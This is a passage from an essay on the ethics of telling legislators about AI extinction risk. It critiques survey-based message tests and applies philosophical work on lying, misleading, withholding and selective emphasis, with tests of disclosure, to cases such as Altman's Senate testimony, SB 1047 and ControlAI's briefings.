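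The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven broad ranges and 61 per cent didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

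The newcomers' reaction is relevant to legislators, few of whom have studied AI. But the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates were already far above those of AI researchers. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was one of its two researchers. Forty people who answered the first survey did not answer the second, and if some of them left unimpressed, the average change would look larger than it was.

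People also answered as soon as the event ended, as they do in most message tests. A speaker's influence can fade within days as people return to other concerns and hear other arguments, and a legislator might not vote on a bill until months after a briefing. A message with no lasting effect could still produce an impressive result on the day, so researchers should ask the same people again several weeks later.

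Readers of surveys can also mistake agreement for priority. In an older survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent. Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A politician who sees the first result may expect voters to reward action on AI, but the second suggests that few would vote on the issue.

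Support for a policy also depends on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for releasing AI safely to either an outright ban or no oversight. Three months later, 68 per cent of voters in the Data for Progress poll backed the Sanders and Casar proposal. The attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings may have changed some minds. Voters may also support a ban when it is the only policy a pollster describes, but choose something milder if offered it.

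Measures of what people do are harder to inflate than their answers about what they would do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) included real petitions on Change.org in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Researchers who test warnings about extinction could likewise count how many people sign a petition or write to a representative.

The last difficulty is that campaign groups can choose to publish only the tests that went well. An advocate called Wilson reported that 79 per cent of people in his pilot said they were more worried after about three minutes of reading. He asked people to judge their own change of mind, which invites them to give the answer he hoped for, and nobody knows how many similar pilots had disappointing results that were never published. Hewitt and colleagues avoided the problem of unpublished results because they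 had a testing company's complete archive, including the advertisements that failed. Groups that campaign on AI could give one another a similarly complete record by registering each test before it begins and publishing the result whatever it is.

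## When tailoring becomes misleading

A message that persuades people in an experiment can still leave a legislator believing something false. The claim on Torres's card that "Even the floor is 10%" might persuade many people. Whether a speaker has treated her listener fairly depends on what she believed, what he was trying to decide and how a reasonable person would have understood her words.

### One sentence used in four ways

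In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) distinguishes lying, which is knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, from deliberately misleading, which is saying something true in order to produce a false belief. Someone who knows little about statistics would be lying if she claimed to be an expert, but she could mislead people into thinking she was one by truthfully mentioning that she had appeared on a United Nations statistics panel.

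The researcher from the earlier example puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, mostly through loss of control. She also thinks that terrorists could use AI to make a virus, though this worries her less. The table shows four ways she could handle that second belief when she meets a legislator.

| | What he asks | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | what worries her most | answers, "Terrorists using AI to make a virus" |
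| Misleading | what worries her most | answers, "Terrorists could use AI to make a virus" |
| Withholding | whether AI could help anyone make a weapon | answers, "Terrorists could use AI to make a virus", and never mentions loss of control |
| Selective emphasis | what he should know about AI | talks for nine minutes about how terrorists could use AI to make a virus, then for one minute about loss of control, which she says worries her more |

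Suppose a legislator asks an expert what worries her most about AI, and she talks about terrorists although something else worries her more. Whether she lies or only misleads can depend on a slight change in wording. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* explains the rule in Saul's book that context adds to what a speaker says only if her words alone could not be true or false. "Terrorists using AI to make a virus" is a lie, because it is a fragment that his question completes, so she has said that this worries her most. "Terrorists could use AI to make a virus" is true as it stands, so she has only implied the falsehood, though the legislator ends up with the same mistaken belief.

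Such a small change of grammar does not seem to make her conduct much better. In *Just go ahead and lie*, Saul concludes that people who feel they must deceive might as well lie, except in special contexts. One of these is the witness stand, so even on Saul's view Altman did better to be vague in the Senate than to lie.

Defenders of misleading reply that the listener draws the false conclusion himself and so shares the blame. Saul compares the listener to someone who carries a bulging wallet through a dangerous area, whose carelessness doesn't make the mugger less guilty. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews isn't fully convinced, because a misled person has to form the false belief, whereas a mugging victim needn't do anything. Philosophers also disagree about whether lying or misleading is worse. Webber (2023) thinks we should generally treat lying as worse, but reports Clea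 Rees's view that misleading is worse because it exploits the listener's trust in what the speaker implies as well as in what she says.

Shared blame is a poor excuse for misleading legislators, who can notice a gap in an answer only if they know roughly what belongs there. Marcus noticed what was missing from Altman's answer because he knew the field, which most of the senators did not. A misleading answer still has one practical advantage over a lie, in that it leaves an accurate record for a better-informed colleague to question.

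Withholding is harder to judge, since nobody can mention everything. Silence misleads when the listener reasonably expects the speaker to have spoken up. A legislator who asks one narrow question about weapons may not expect this, but one who invited the researcher to explain the dangers of AI certainly does. Selective emphasis is usually the least troubling of the four because the listener does hear what the speaker believes. It can still mislead if the belief appears where he is unlikely to notice it, such as the forty-seventh note in Altman's written testimony.

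People can also mislead through carelessness. Saul describes a health official who hears that COVID-19 rates are falling and announces it without checking. This is a negligent falsehood, although a bartender who repeated the same rumour to a friend might not be negligent. Torres's "floor" of 10 per cent looks like a negligent falsehood too, since anyone preparing visitors for Congress should check such a figure. In another of Saul's examples, the official truthfully says that confirmed cases are falling but forgets that people may not know about a shortage of tests. A campaigner who tells a legislator only that researchers' fear of extinction has doubled misleads in much the same way.

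Finally, other people can misuse a careful statement. Many repeated Hubinger's 10 per cent without his later remark about present models. Saul thinks experts sometimes have to step in when this happens. Her example is the statistician Mebane. Conspiracy theorists used his earlier work on detecting election fraud to support their claims about the 2020 American election. Within days of the vote, he published a paper explaining that the test people were citing did not work on the election's figures.

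### Being effective and being honest

In a 1989 magazine interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the conflict between honesty and influence. He said that scientists owed people the whole truth with all its caveats, but that as human beings they also wanted to prevent a disaster. To do that they needed media coverage, he said, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to balance being effective with being honest, and he hoped that this meant being both.

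Critics have quoted Schneider's scary scenarios ever since and left out the ending. The economist Julian Simon even attributed to him a sentence about "stretching the truth" that he had never said. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, quotes only the middle of the passage and calls it a recommendation to distort the science. Schneider answered in 1996 that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He was right to complain about the misquotation, but "we have to" does sound like advice, and someone who discusses exaggeration in an interview should expect hostile readers to quote that line.

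Schneider's remedies are useful for a ten-minute meeting. One is to choose metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The researcher might compare AI companies to a ship's crew who disagree about whether there is ice ahead but are still going at full speed. Another is to write at several lengths, from short editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. She could leave a page giving her estimate, her reasons and the range of other researchers' estimates. He also advised scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and to warn audiences that what could happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, whereas what to do about it depends on values. The ship metaphor breaks this last rule because it implies that the crew should slow down.

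Later writers tried to leave less to individual judgement than Schneider had. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, name five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They consider some important in themselves and others only as means, which a scientist may trade off against one another. Precision is an obvious one to trade. A researcher who tells a legislator "about one in five" does little harm by skipping the details of how she arrived at it, but much more by leaving out her uncertainty, because he may then mistake a guess for a measurement.

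The philosopher Stephen John rejects most of this. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, summarises his reasons before disputing them. A spokesperson for a scientific body may properly report its consensus even if she privately doubts it. A scientist convinced by evidence that nobody has reviewed should not announce the conclusion as science. Openness can destroy trust when the public has a naive idea of how scientists work. Admitting uncertainty can paralyse policy, so a falsely precise claim may sometimes be better at leading people to a true belief. John grants that honesty should be the default. In place of those obligations, he proposes that scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful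 speaking", which roughly means making a claim because it would be useful for people to believe it, when the evidence doesn't establish it.

His worry about trust has some support. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. It concludes that scientists should correct the public's idealised picture of science so that they won't need to lie to be trusted.

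John's critics object that experts have a bad record of judging what other people can bear. Moore (2018) cites a survey published in 1961 suggesting that 90 per cent of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared suicides, without good evidence. The people who assured ControlAI that no parliamentarian would sign anything containing the word "extinction" made a similar mistake. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as paternalist. Figdor adds that a scientific body is only one of the competing sources audiences choose between. This is especially true for legislators, because if a witness hides a caveat, a lobbyist for the other side may tell them about it the same week.

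John's argument is also weaker for AI than for climate change. He has in mind bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments and can report a consensus. No such consensus exists on extinction from AI. A legislator who hears Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent learns what Hinton thinks, so the estimate is useless to him if Hinton doesn't mean it. And nobody can use a false claim to lead people to the truth about extinction, because nobody knows the truth. But John is right that scientists shouldn't present a private conviction as an established finding. The researcher can give her estimate of 20 per cent if she makes clear that it is her own judgement.

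### Caution can distort too

Climate science suggests that understating a danger carries its own risks, though speakers who are unsure how much to say often assume it is the safe choice. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed comparisons between the IPCC's projections and what later happened. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Several other projections had also been too low, and few had been too high.

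The IPCC's 2007 report shows how careful people can produce a misleading number. It projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The IPCC knew that the great ice sheets might begin to slide into the sea faster, but its models couldn't predict this, so the report left any future acceleration out of the range and said so in the caveats. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Nobody had lied, but an official who read only the range might have built a sea wall far too low. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer use the report as their main example of figures that could lead audiences to underestimate a risk.

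Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, partly because their profession values restraint and partly because a false alarm harms them more than a missed one. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and the hole did not appear. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, although the scientists had said "could" and their chemistry was sound. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did open in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that climate scientists' best guesses were often more dire than what they put in the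 IPCC's reports.

A witness who leaves out her own estimate to sound moderate may therefore be passing on a bias. Brysse and colleagues suggest that refusing to give an estimate might be the ultimate form of under-prediction. However, they had only a few studies, and the IPCC's first report had predicted more warming than occurred. Climate scientists could also check their projections against tide gauges, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way. Brysse and colleagues' work shows that caution can distort predictions, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are too cautious.

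### Relevance and shared ground

Tailoring a message can be a form of respect. A legislator has a particular decision to make, and a speaker who recites everything she believes leaves him to work out which parts matter. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer include relevance to the audience among their principles for this reason. A speaker helps a legislator on a hospital committee by starting with what AI could do to hospitals.

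Building a coalition also requires tailoring the message. A trade unionist who fears for jobs and a researcher who fears extinction can both support outside audits of AI companies. Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Democracies could hardly pass laws without them. They aren't deceptive as long as each partner knows roughly what the others want.

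The trouble starts when the coalition faces a choice on which its members' reasons support different answers. Suppose a committee offers to exempt models that a company uses only internally. The trade unionist might accept, because customers never see those models. The researcher can't, because a system could escape its developers even if nobody ever sells it. If she has talked only about harm to customers, her refusal will look unreasonable. Supporters of SB 1047 had a similar problem when Newsom asked why the bill covered only the largest models.

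### When a frank speaker is wrong

A candid speaker passes on her errors along with her knowledge. Yudkowsky and LeCun both appear sincere, but their estimates are so far apart that at least one of them must be far too confident. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that expertise can do harm if it creates unwarranted confidence, and that experts therefore owe decision-makers a candid account of what they don't know. Hesitancy can also do harm, because people may overlook a timid claim in favour of overstated ones.

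A group of witnesses who say nothing false and hide nothing can still mislead a committee, depending on who comes forward. Suppose ten equally qualified researchers put the chance of extinction at 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 30 and 80 per cent. The median is 7.5 per cent and the mean is about 16. If only the three most worried ask to testify, the average estimate the committee hears is almost 42 per cent. If only the three least worried do, it is 2 per cent.

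People with extreme views have more reason to seek an audience, so campaigns that reward bluntness risk making those views seem more common than they are. Each witness can reduce this risk by saying how her estimate compares with those of her colleagues. For example, a researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 per cent would have to disclose that none of her colleagues puts it above 30. Researchers with moderate estimates can also help by testifying, even though "perhaps 10 per cent" is less likely to make headlines.

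Frank speakers have reason to be humble about their estimates, but this doesn't justify hiding them. An overconfident witness who conceals her reasoning is still overconfident, and the legislator loses the chance to find the flaw in it. If she tells him her estimate is 95 per cent, he can discount it. If she talks only about audits, her enthusiasm for them is much harder to discount, because he doesn't know that it rests on that estimate.

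### Four tests

A speaker can ask four questions before a meeting, and others can ask them about her afterwards.

One test is whether the omitted belief is material, meaning that it could reasonably change the listener's decision. If a legislator is drafting a rule on labels for AI-generated images, an AI researcher's fear of extinction probably makes no difference to the wording. If he is deciding whether AI developers should need a licence, her fear might decide his vote. If he is choosing which subject to spend the year on, almost any AI researcher's worst fear is material.

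The publicity test is whether the listener would reasonably feel deceived if he saw what the researcher tells other audiences. It adapts a test that the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed for lies. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains that neither party to a lie is a good judge of it. Liars convince themselves too easily that they have a good cause, and people who have been lied to almost never accept the excuse. Bok therefore asks whether a reasonable public would accept the reasons for the lie, and advises consulting "persons of all allegiances". For the researcher, this means trying out her plan on someone who dislikes AI regulation as well as on her friends. Bok also stresses, in *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, that deceit in public life burdens the whole community. Legislators who catch one AI researcher shading the truth may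 well trust the next one less.

How much a speaker must disclose depends partly on her role. Witnesses and official advisers have the strongest duty to disclose, because legislators rely on them for information they can't get elsewhere. A company head who asks for regulation of his own industry also has a strong duty. People expect a campaigner to argue for one side, so she may leave more of the opposing case to her opponents, but she still must not deceive.

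One test for misleading tailoring is whether the policy a speaker requests fits the danger she believes in. Outsiders can't see her beliefs, but they can compare her request with the danger she describes. If she says she expects extinction but asks only for annual reports, she may think nothing stronger can pass, plan to ask for more later, or not mean what she says about extinction. She can remove the doubt by also stating her ideal policy.

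The table applies these questions to the main cases. The answers for October 2026 depend on news reports of long hearings.

| Case | Did they leave out something material? | Would a reasonable listener feel deceived? | Did the role demand disclosure? | Did the request fit the fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Yes, extinction was the best reason for his licensing plan | Probably, as he had recently spoken of "lights out for all of us" | Yes, he was under oath and a senator asked about his biggest nightmare | Largely, an agency could refuse a licence |
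| Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | Partly, he named the threat to humanity but not its likelihood | Perhaps a little, after his podcast estimate that October | Yes, as a witness | Partly, tests help if someone can act on the results |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Partly, it named extinction but no likelihood, cause or remedy | No, everyone read the same words | Not for most signatories | Unclear, it requested no policy |
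| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes, if its backers feared extinction, which explained the focus on large models | Perhaps, though some backers' fears were public | Somewhat, sponsors owe colleagues their reasons | Yes for some backers, no for others |
| ControlAI's British briefings | Partly, they named extinction but understated disagreement among experts | Perhaps, on learning that the group wanted a ban | Less, as campaigners | Not at first, but Sobel's bill did |
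| Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Little, though Hubinger's remark about present models came late | No, they wrote for everyone | No, nobody had called them as witnesses | Coxon's did; the other two mainly described the danger |
| Company witnesses, October 2026 | Yes, such as whether OpenAI met Dwyer's standard | Probably in Graham's case, given Amodei's and Hubinger's figures | Yes, especially in New York, under oath | Partly, some supported binding rules |

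### Where the answers conflict

Altman's request fitted his fear better than his explanation did. His explanation could still have done harm even if Congress had created an agency suited to the danger he had in mind, because senators who don't know the reason for a policy can't defend it against objections or tell when they should give it up. In this case, whether the reason was material to the senators should count for more than whether the request fitted the fear.

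The one-sentence statement does well on publicity for a slightly worrying reason. Someone who gives every audience the same vague text will never be caught contradicting himself. The July 2026 letter on pacing, which uses the phrase "emerging risks", has the same advantage. Readers can catch a speaker who tells audiences contradictory things by comparing what he told each of them, but they will notice vagueness only if they ask what the text leaves out.

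Whether campaigning for SB 1047 was misleading depends on what each supporter believed. One might have thought, as Shlegeris did, that the bill would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Another might have thought the bill itself nearly useless but hoped it would lead to a ban. Even if both had handed out the same leaflet, only the second would have been hiding her aim. If she had said publicly that she wanted a ban, she would still have been asking for less than she wanted, but nobody could reasonably have felt deceived.

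ControlAI told American legislators about the ban openly but raised it only gradually with British ones. A British parliamentarian who signed early may have felt misled on learning about the ban. The complaint would be fairly mild, because ControlAI had told him about the danger and he could have asked about its long-term aims.

The role test has conflicting implications in Hubinger's case. He had no duty to volunteer his estimate on social media. But because he leads alignment science at Anthropic, people were bound to treat his words as more than a private opinion, so he had a duty to take care over how they would understand him. He was very candid but somewhat careless about the order in which he said things.

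Graham, by contrast, spoke for Anthropic. John argues that a spokesperson may give the organisation's position and keep his own to himself. That excuses Graham from offering a personal probability, but it doesn't justify leaving Julie Menin with the impression that Anthropic had nothing to tell her. He could have mentioned Amodei's public estimate without revealing his own views.
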